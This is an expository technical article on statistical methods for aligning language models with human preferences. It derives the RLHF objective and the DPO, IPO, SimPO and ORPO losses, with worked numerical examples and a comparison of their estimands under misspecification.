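# Statistical methods for aligning language models with human preferences, compared with RLHF

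## Preference data and how standard RLHF uses them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then use many thousands of these choices to make the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one or state a rule for one.

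Preference labels are noisy data, and any procedure that learns from them is an estimator in the statistical sense, meaning that it takes data and returns a guess about an unknown quantity. Standard RLHF first estimates a numerical score for answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed many alternatives that merge these two stages, replace one of them, or start from different data. All of these alternatives respond to standard RLHF's assumptions about what a comparison means.

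### What a comparison records

A data point consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models' answers. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Papers in this field write x for the prompt, y_w for the preferred ("winning") response and y_l for the other one. Most methods use only the triple (x, y_w, y_l).

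The triple doesn't record why the annotator preferred one answer. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also much longer and more cautious, so an annotator who likes long answers would have produced the same label as one who checked the facts. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. The triple also tends to omit how strong the preference was. Some early projects asked annotators to rate each pair on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, then reduced the rating to a binary label before training.

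### The three steps

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives π(y|x), the probability that the model answers prompt x with exactly that response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a policy. Training on preferences moves probability from some responses to others.

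OpenAI set the pattern for this with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of that work in detail.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. The result serves as the reference policy, π_ref.
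2. Reward modelling. Labellers ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings, that is, a function r(x, y) that gives each prompt and response a numerical score.
3. Policy optimisation. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts with no human in the loop, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the probability of answers with high scores.

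Labellers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Only the second and third steps involve preferences, which is why researchers use the term "two-stage RLHF".

### From labels to rewards

To turn labels into scores, one has to assume something about how labels arise. Nearly all RLHF work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

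P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds that annotators prefer response A to response B equal A's reward minus B's. If the rewards are equal, annotators choose each response half the time. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. Annotators then prefer A to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731, B to C with the same probability, and A to C with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

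Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula from random utility, a model of how annotators choose. On each occasion, the annotator perceives the reward of each response plus a random disturbance, and picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Economists call the same model the binary logit, and have used it for decades to study choices such as how people travel to work.

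Given n comparisons, the log-likelihood of a candidate reward function is

ℓ(r) = Σ log σ(r(x_i, y_w,i) − r(x_i, y_l,i)),

with the sum running over the comparisons i = 1, …, n. Maximum likelihood selects the reward function under which the observed labels are most probable. If 100 annotators compare A with B and 73 choose A, the estimated reward difference is log(73/27), or 0.99.

Real preference data almost never repeat a pair like this, so the reward model has to generalize from one prompt to another. It does this using a vector of features, φ(x, y), that the network inside a language model computes from a prompt and response. This vector has 4,096 entries for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of the entries, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y). The reward difference is then η·[φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)], and fitting η is an ordinary logistic regression without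 an intercept, whose predictors are the differences between the two responses' features.

Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, show that each comparison shifts the estimates in proportion to the observed outcome minus the predicted probability. If the current estimates give A a 0.881 chance of beating C, this difference is 0.119 when A wins and −0.881 when C wins. With fixed features, the log-likelihood is concave, so a search that climbs it cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Developers of large models usually lose this guarantee because they train the whole network, not only the last layer of weights.

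Preference labels are noisy. In the InstructGPT project, two labellers agreed on which of two responses was better 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and every labeller followed the same Bradley-Terry model, that rate would correspond to a preference probability of about 0.84 and a reward difference of about 1.6. OpenAI's reward models matched individual labellers about as often as labellers matched each other, predicting the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of labellers held out of training with 69.6%.

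Comparisons are also less independent than the likelihood assumes. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. These pairs carry much less information than the same number of separate judgements. When all the pairs were shuffled into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together in training prevented this.

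### Why only reward differences can be estimated

The likelihood depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves every preference probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish (2, 1, 0) from (102, 101, 100). The added amount can also vary from prompt to prompt, because r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) fit any dataset equally well for any function f. Statisticians say that the data do not identify the level of the reward.

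Rewards therefore can't be compared across prompts. A reward of 3 for an answer to a cookery question and a reward of 1 for an answer to a legal question do not show that the first answer is better, because no annotator compared the two. Features shared between prompts do not help, because any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt.

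Developers set the reward's level by convention. OpenAI shifted its reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average reward of zero. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) requires the reward to average zero under some fixed distribution of responses, and Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one response is enough to make the maximum unique. The reward's unit is also set by convention. Doubling both the gaps between rewards and the random disturbance in annotators' judgments would produce the same labels, so the Bradley-Terry model fixes the size of the disturbance in advance.

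Fortunately the missing level does no harm to the final policy, as the next step makes clear.

### From rewards to a policy

The obvious way to use a reward model is to look for the policy with the highest expected reward. That policy would give each prompt its single top-scoring response, and the reward model is least trustworthy on responses unlike those that annotators saw. Two-stage RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference. For each prompt it maximises

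J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses drawn from π. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 sets the price.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Write out the objective for one prompt:

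J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the two terms in the bracket combine into a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] ).

The quantity in the inner square bracket is positive but does not sum to one over responses. Call its sum Z(x), and divide by it to obtain a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

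Substituting this back gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. So the best policy is π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a real network can only approximate π*.

This example uses the same three responses, with β = 1 and a reference policy that produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

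| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.179 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing by it gives the last column. The worst response, C, goes from the most common under the reference policy to the rarest, but its probability stays above zero. A policy that always answered A would get the full reward of 2 minus a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a net value of 0.39. That is less than the reference policy's 0.70 and well below the optimum, log Z = 1.03. A smaller β reduces the penalty for departing from the reference policy, so the optimal probability of A rises to 0.80 at β = 0.5. At β = 5 it is only 0.26, and C remains the most common answer.

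Adding 100 to all three rewards multiplies every entry of the fourth column and Z by e^100, so the last column does not change. The optimal policy does not depend on the part of the reward that comparisons cannot identify.

One can compute π* by hand for three responses, but not for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 16 billion possible responses of just two tokens. Standard RLHF instead approaches π* by trial and error, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them, shifts probability towards those that scored well, and limits the size of each shift. Liu and colleagues list the computation required for this repeated sampling among the method's main drawbacks, along with its dependence on the quality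 of the reward model.

### What would make the answer right

Comparing this procedure with its rivals takes four terms from statistics.

An estimand is the quantity that a method would recover from unlimited data. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the estimand of reward modelling is the set of reward differences for the people who supplied the labels, and the estimand of the whole two-stage procedure is the corresponding π*. Both reflect those people's preferences rather than goodness in the abstract. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the fitted reward approximates human preferences, not a true reward, which nobody observes. OpenAI's researchers similarly acknowledged that they had trained InstructGPT towards the preferences of their labellers and of themselves.

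Consistency means that the estimate converges to its intended target as the data grow. If the true reward difference between A and B is 1, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.23 after 100 comparisons and about 0.023 after 10,000. For a full reward model, consistency requires that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that the data contain comparisons informative about every difference that matters.

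Misspecification means that the truth lies outside the set of models a method can fit. Bradley-Terry is a strong assumption because it requires log-odds to add. If A beats B with probability 0.731 and B beats C with probability 0.731, then A must beat C with probability 0.881. If the true figure is instead 0.6, perhaps because annotators notice different things when they see A and C side by side, no three rewards can reproduce all these probabilities, and maximum likelihood gives a compromise. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the estimated reward for A exceeds that for B by about 0.46, however large the dataset. With ten times as many comparisons of A with B and of B with C as of A with C, the difference is about 0.88, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Under misspecification, the estimand therefore depends on which pairs the developers ask about and how often,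 and more data of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

The suboptimality gap measures what such errors cost: it is the amount by which the value of the learned policy falls below that of the best policy, when one scores both with the true objective. The derivation above supplies a formula for it. Since J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), the gap for any policy π is β KL(π ‖ π*). Say that the reward model gets A and B right but gives C a reward of 1.5 in place of 0. Optimising against this reward produces A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.33, 0.18 and 0.49. The true value of that policy is 0.77 against an optimum of 1.03, a gap of 0.26, so a single mistaken score has wiped out nearly four fifths of the improvement over the reference policy. (Some theorems leave out the penalty and compare expected rewards only.)

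Chi and colleagues report a theoretical bound on the gap for a cautious variant of reward fitting, which disfavours reward functions that yield high values. If the reward is linear in known features and the data cover the relevant responses well enough, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so halving the gap takes four times as much data.

Mathematics and code often pose a different statistical problem, because a program can check whether the final answer is correct or whether the code passes its tests. Developers then observe the reward directly and don't need a preference model to infer it. They still have to find out which responses earn the reward and whether the check captures what they want.

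### Where the alternatives depart

Where people's judgement is the only guide, the alternatives differ from two-stage RLHF in the preference model, the fitting step, the data, or how outputs are chosen. Some methods work with preference probabilities directly, because a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no assignment of rewards can produce. Others keep the Bradley-Terry model but change the fitting step. For example, direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula for π* to fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Others change the data, for instance by learning from single responses that users have marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by selecting which pairs annotators see. Finally, the developer can leave the language model unchanged, sample several responses to each prompt, and return the one with the highest score.

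## Fitting the policy directly to comparisons

Two-stage RLHF uses its estimated reward function only to compute a policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The formula π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) gives the best policy's probabilities in terms of the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward.

### Deriving the DPO loss

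Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

This looks useless at first, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Write h for the difference that remains:

h(y, y') = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)).

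For the best policy, r(x, y) − r(x, y') = β h(y, y'), and the probability that annotators prefer y to y' is σ(β h(y, y')). The best policy is unknown, so DPO puts the policy under training in its place and chooses the one that makes the observed labels most probable. That means minimising

L(π) = −Σ log σ(β h(y_w, y_l)),

with the sum running over the comparisons. The network can compute every term in one pass over each response.

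In the running example, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and β = 1, the best policy moved their probabilities from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179. The log-ratios are log(0.529/0.2) = 0.973 for A, −0.027 for B and −1.027 for C. These differ by 1 between A and B and between B and C, matching the differences in true reward, as the algebra requires.

Researchers call β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) the implicit reward. In the example, each implicit reward equals the true reward minus 1.027, which is log Z. Comparisons don't determine the level of the reward, so DPO sets it by requiring that the policy's probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it can do this without loss of generality, because under mild assumptions every reward function differs from some policy's implicit reward only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

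For each comparison, a gradient step on the loss raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), with a weight of β times the probability that the current policy assigns to the wrong outcome, σ(−β h(y_w, y_l)). This probability is the residual, which also weights the gradient when a reward model is fitted. Training usually starts at the reference policy, where all implicit rewards are zero and the residual is one half for every pair. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

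DPO doesn't sample responses during training. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), it keeps two models in memory, the policy and the reference, while standard RLHF keeps four.

### What the equivalence requires

People often describe DPO as solving the same problem as RLHF. That holds under conditions, and they do different jobs.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whether or not preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that some finite reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss. That policy is correct only if the model holds; otherwise, both methods reach the same compromise. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026)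 shows that a bigger network doesn't help, because for any three responses A, B and C, the reward difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, however flexible the reward function is.

The policy class must also include the optimal policy, which real networks may be unable to represent. The developer must know the reference probabilities too, since they enter the loss directly. Many public datasets contain responses from unreleased models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute reference on the preferred responses, which brings it closer to the model that produced the data but does not recover that model.

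Finally, the comparisons must contain enough information to determine the policy. They must cover the responses that matter, and the loss must have a finite minimiser, a condition that fails more easily than it might seem.

### When one response always wins

Suppose y beats y' in every comparison between them. The loss on each comparison is −log σ(β h(y, y')), which falls towards zero as h grows but never reaches it, so no finite h minimizes it. If the policy is flexible enough to treat the pair separately from the rest of the data, the likelihood keeps rising as the probability of y' goes to zero. Statisticians call the same problem in logistic regression separation. It occurs when a predictor splits the outcomes perfectly, which makes the maximum-likelihood coefficient infinite.

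The penalty strength β is supposed to keep the policy near the reference, but here it does not limit how far the policy can move to lower the loss. The loss falls to 0.0067 at h = 5 when β = 1, and at h = 1 when β = 5. A larger β reduces how far the policy has to move to reach a given loss, but in both cases moving further lowers the loss even more.

A few annotators can all choose the same response even when people's preferences are divided. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in which the true probability of preferring one response is 0.8. If three independent annotators judge such a pair, all three choose the preferred response with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so about half of these pairs would look one-sided in that direction. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them looks one-sided.

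In theory, two-stage RLHF faces the same infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted, with finite gaps between its scores. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference policy. If the reward model stops at a gap of 3 and the reference policy makes the two responses equally likely, the rejected response keeps a probability of 0.047 at β = 1 and 0.354 at β = 5. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Their explanation of why RLHF might be more robust is plausible, but they don't test it on language models, and they acknowledge that stopping DPO's training early also limits the problem.

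Their simulations do show the effect on a small scale. They gave DPO one comparison for each pair among three responses, with A beating B, B beating C and A beating C, and trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. For every value of β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always answers A.

### Total preference and the ΨPO objective

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. A method that maximises average log-odds therefore favours making a near-certain win slightly more certain over winning an extra tenth of close contests.

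They propose a general objective in which this transformation is a choice. Let μ be the distribution that supplies the opposing responses, and let p(y ≻ y'|x) be the probability that annotators prefer y to y'. The Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO) objective is to maximise

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'|x))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π, y' comes from μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function on the interval from 0 to 1. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the first term becomes the expected reward of π minus the expected reward of μ. The second of these doesn't depend on π, so the objective reduces to that of RLHF.

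The simplest alternative is to use the probabilities untransformed, with Ψ(q) = q. The first term is then the total preference for π over μ, which is the probability that annotators prefer a response drawn from π to one drawn from μ. In the running example, with the reference policy as μ, A beats a response drawn from μ with probability 0.760, B with 0.569 and C with 0.355 (a response facing itself counts as half a win). Weighting these by the RLHF policy's probabilities of 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179 gives a total preference of 0.63 for the RLHF policy over the reference.

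### Identity preference optimisation

Maximising total preference under the KL penalty has the same form as the RLHF problem, with the average win rate p(y ≻ μ) playing the part of the reward. The best policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β), and for any two responses it satisfies

h(y, y') = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)]/β.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive identity preference optimisation (IPO), which treats the equation as a regression. This avoids having to estimate the win rates with a separate model and then run reinforcement learning. The natural loss is the expected squared difference between the equation's two sides. The win rates are unknown, but I/β can replace the right-hand side, where the label I for each comparison is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost.

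This substitution works because h = u(y) − u(y'), where u(y) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). For a given pair, the average of I is p(y ≻ y'), not a difference between two win rates. But if y and y' are independent draws from μ, the average of h·I and the average of h·[p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)] both equal the average of u(y)[2p(y ≻ μ) − 1]. The two squared losses therefore differ only by a constant, and the same policy minimises both.

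Each comparison also counts twice, once as (y_w, y_l) with label 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with label 0. Averaging the two terms gives

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²),

where h stands for h(y_w, y_l). Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss, the sum over comparisons of

(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))².

DPO rewards any increase in h, however large it already is. IPO penalises h for overshooting 1/(2β) as much as for falling short. Take two responses that the reference policy makes equally likely, with annotators always preferring the first. The best policies give the first response these probabilities:

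| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.622 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.525 |

When annotators disagree, IPO fits a value of h below the target. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A over B, and these are the only data, the best h is (0.73 − 0.27)/(2β), or 0.23 at β = 1, where DPO would give 0.99. With many responses, the optimal h can't exceed 1/β, because average win rates can't differ by more than 1.

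IPO, however, has a different estimand from RLHF. On the running example with β = 1, IPO's optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.256, 0.317 and 0.427, so the worst response, C, is still the most common. Lowering β to 0.2 gives 0.524, 0.303 and 0.173, close to the RLHF policy at β = 1. A value of β tuned for one method therefore has a different effect in the other.

IPO's estimand also depends on which responses each response is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the optimal policy as an explicit function of the preference probabilities, the sampling distribution μ and the reference policy. Suppose μ changes from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) over responses A, B and C, while annotators' preferences stay the same. The gap in win rate between A and B grows from 0.190 to 0.223, and the gap between B and C shrinks from 0.215 to 0.166. When Bradley-Terry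 holds, DPO's estimand doesn't change in this way, because the true reward differences fit every pair at once.

DPO and IPO would disagree about which response is best less often than their formulas suggest. When both members of each pair are independent draws from μ, the maximum-likelihood rewards reproduce every response's average win rate, even if Bradley-Terry is false, so they rank responses in the same order as IPO does. This makes a simulation by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues puzzling. With four responses and partly cyclic preferences, they report that at β = 0.1 IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first. The fourth has an average win rate of 0.69 and the first 0.50, and the reference policy was uniform, so with equally frequent pairs DPO's optimum should also favour the fourth. The way they sampled pairs or ran the training may explain the difference.

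"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" uses three or four abstract responses in all of its experiments and leaves tests on language models to future work. Its case for IPO is a sound mathematical argument about bounded targets, but it provides little evidence about how much DPO overfits at scale.

### When the preferred response loses probability

The DPO and IPO losses both depend on h, the difference between two log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that such losses tie the ratio of the two responses' probabilities to its reference value, but don't constrain either probability on its own. The loss can therefore improve while both probabilities fall, as long as the losing response's probability falls by a larger factor. Researchers call a fall in the preferred response's probability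 likelihood displacement.

If annotators compare only A and B, and the true reward difference is 1, then with β = 1 every policy that makes A 1.81 times as likely as B minimises the DPO loss. The RLHF optimum, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179, is one such policy. Another gives them probabilities of 0.129, 0.071 and 0.8, which makes A less likely than it was under the reference policy and puts most of the probability on C, the worst answer.

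If a model could adjust each response's score separately, a DPO step on a comparison would always raise the probability of the preferred response. But in a language model, responses share parameters, so a change that makes one response less likely also affects similar ones. Let g_w and g_l be the parameter gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. A small step on one comparison moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, which changes log π(y_w|x) in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l. The preferred response therefore loses probability when g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². Roughly, this happens when the same parameter changes affect both responses but affect the rejected one more strongly.

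Suppose training can change only how much the model favours apologies. A contains one apology, B contains two and C contains none. To make A more likely relative to B, the model has to apologise less, which raises C's probability the most. The DPO optimum multiplies the weight of each response by e^(−1) per apology, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.120, 0.066 and 0.814. This policy fits the comparisons perfectly. Two-stage RLHF would produce the same policy with a reward model based only on apologies, so the error comes from extrapolating from A and B to C. A separate reward model that uses other features might give C a low score.

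In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) also attribute likelihood displacement to the limits of a fixed dataset. None of these arguments establishes how often displacement happens in large models or how much harm it does. Finding out requires measuring the response probabilities directly.

Displacement does harm when the probability moves to worse responses, but a fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a fault. In the running example, B beats C, yet the RLHF optimum lowers B's probability from 0.3 to 0.292 because A is better than both. If both responses in a pair are wrong, a good policy should make both rarer.

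Developers can't tell from the training loss whether the preferred and rejected responses are both losing probability. Wills and colleagues analyse DPO as a classifier and define its accuracy as how often the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. They show that this accuracy falls short of the best achievable by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.005 lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. They also note that both responses may lose probability even when this accuracy is high.

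A model can be accurate in this sense and still be more likely to give the losing response than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this can happen even when IPO reaches zero loss on a pair. If the reference policy makes the losing response three times as likely as the preferred one and β = 1, a policy that hits the target of 0.5 exactly still makes it 1.8 times as likely.

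### Dropping the reference policy

Two popular variants, SimPO and ORPO, remove π_ref from the loss, so they use less memory and don't require the reference probabilities.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) scores a response by β times its average log-probability per token. With |y| for the number of tokens in y, its loss for one comparison, as Raheja and Pochhi give it, is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

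where γ > 0 is a margin that the developer sets. Dividing by length addresses a bias towards long answers. It also breaks the link between score and probability. A 50-token response with a log-probability of −50 averages −1 per token, and a 200-token response with a log-probability of −160 averages −0.8. The second gets the better score, although the model is e^110 times less likely to produce it.

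DPO's derivation relies on the implicit reward being the reward for which the policy is optimal under a KL penalty. SimPO's score lacks this property, so its estimand isn't the RLHF policy even when Bradley-Terry holds. The margin γ also prevents the loss from being read literally as the likelihood of a label. When two responses have equal scores and γ = 1, the formula gives each a 0.269 probability of winning, but the two probabilities should sum to one. The loss can still be read as training a classifier to separate winners from losers. Unlike IPO's target, the margin doesn't limit the gap between their scores, so one-sided comparisons can still push the losing response's probability towards zero.

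Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) merges preference training with the supervised fine-tuning that normally comes before it. Its loss is the usual imitation loss on the preferred response plus λ times a penalty based on the ratio between the odds of the two responses, where an event with probability p has odds p/(1 − p). The imitation term works against displacement because it pushes up the preferred response's probability.

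With λ = 0 and unlimited data, however, imitation would make the policy converge to the distribution of winning responses in the dataset. If annotators compare pairs drawn from the reference policy in the running example, that distribution is 0.304 for A, 0.342 for B and 0.355 for C. C has the highest probability, despite losing most of its comparisons with the others, because it appears so often. A positive λ moves the policy away from this distribution towards one that separates winners from losers. The result depends on λ and on how the developers collected the pairs, and it no longer corresponds to maximising a reward with a penalty for departing from a known starting point.

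## DPO and two-stage RLHF compared

DPO and two-stage RLHF are designed to find the same policy, but language models rarely meet all the conditions under which both methods find it. When those conditions aren't met, the two methods make different errors, depending on whether a network is too limited to represent its target or there are too few comparisons to estimate it.

### Unlimited data and limited models

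In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) first consider networks with limited capacity. They assume unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference policy, annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model, and training that always finds the exact optimum. They judge each method by J(π), the expected true reward minus the KL penalty. The result then depends on the reward class, which contains every reward function the reward model can represent, and the policy class, which contains every policy the language model can represent.

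| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class lacks the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Both methods find the best policy | RLHF does as well as DPO or better |
| **Reward class lacks the true reward** | DPO does as well as RLHF or better | Either method can win |

Suppose that only the policy class is inadequate. The first stage of RLHF recovers the true reward, and the second searches the available policies for the one with the highest J, so no method confined to the same policies can do better. DPO searches the same policies but ranks them by how well their implicit rewards predict the labels. If none of them predicts the labels perfectly, the best predictor may not have the highest J. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO, which collects labels on fresh responses during training, still falls short of RLHF, even with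 a sampling scheme designed to bring its loss close to J.

When only the reward class is inadequate, DPO has the advantage. Take the running example, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and β = 1. Suppose the reward model has to give A and B the same score, perhaps because they differ in a detail its features don't capture. The best it can do is score both 1.33 above C. The optimal policy for those scores gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.316, 0.475 and 0.209, and its J is 0.93. DPO with a flexible policy reaches the optimum of 1.03 because it doesn't use that reward model.

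When the reward class and the policy class are both inadequate, which method performs better depends on how the classes relate to each other. DPO's policy is always the best policy for its own implicit reward, just as RLHF's policy is the best available one for its reward model, so the comparison depends on which method learns the more useful reward. If the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards that the policy class can express, both methods fit the same function to the same labels and perform equally well. If one class is larger, Shi and colleagues show that either method can perform better, regardless of which class it is. The larger class fits the labels better, but that doesn't guarantee a better policy.

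In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a related equivalence that also holds for finite datasets, whatever their size and whichever responses they cover. When the reward model and policy classes express the same rewards, fitting a reward model and then optimising against it gives the same policy as maximising the likelihood directly. If the objective includes a reference policy, the proof also requires the policy class to contain the optimum. They also use information theory to argue that a reward model can't contain more information about preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and that responses the policy generates during training add none. On this view, the first stage can only lose information, which makes it puzzling that RLHF so often does better in practice.

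Shi and colleagues suggest that the two classes differ in practice, citing InstructGPT, where a reward model with 6 billion parameters was used to train a policy with 175 billion. This difference in size alone doesn't put InstructGPT in the part of the table that favours DPO, because the policy also has a harder function to represent.

### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO converges to when the policy class is too small. Let n(y, y') be the number of times that annotators compare y with y', and let r be the true reward. Among all the implicit rewards r̂ that the policy class can express, DPO selects the one that minimises

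Σ n(y, y') KL( σ(r(y) − r(y')) ‖ σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y')) ),

where the KL divergence is between two coin flips, one with the true preference probability and the other with the predicted one. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express. If the true reward lies in that set, the projection leaves it unchanged, and the counts n(y, y') don't matter. If it lies outside, the counts decide where the projection lands.

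Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is the best. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the weight on response 1 therefore lowers the weight on response 2 by the same factor. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three responses equally likely. DPO has to match the following differences.

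| Pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus 2 | −1 | 2βθ |
| 1 minus 3 | 1 | βθ |
| 2 minus 3 | 2 | −βθ |

The first and third rows require a negative θ, and the second requires a positive one. If comparisons of responses 1 and 3 dominate the data, DPO sets βθ close to 1. At β = 10, θ is then about 0.1, and the three probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. DPO now ranks response 1 above the better response 2. The expected reward falls from 1 before training to 0.968, even though the labels are unlimited and follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

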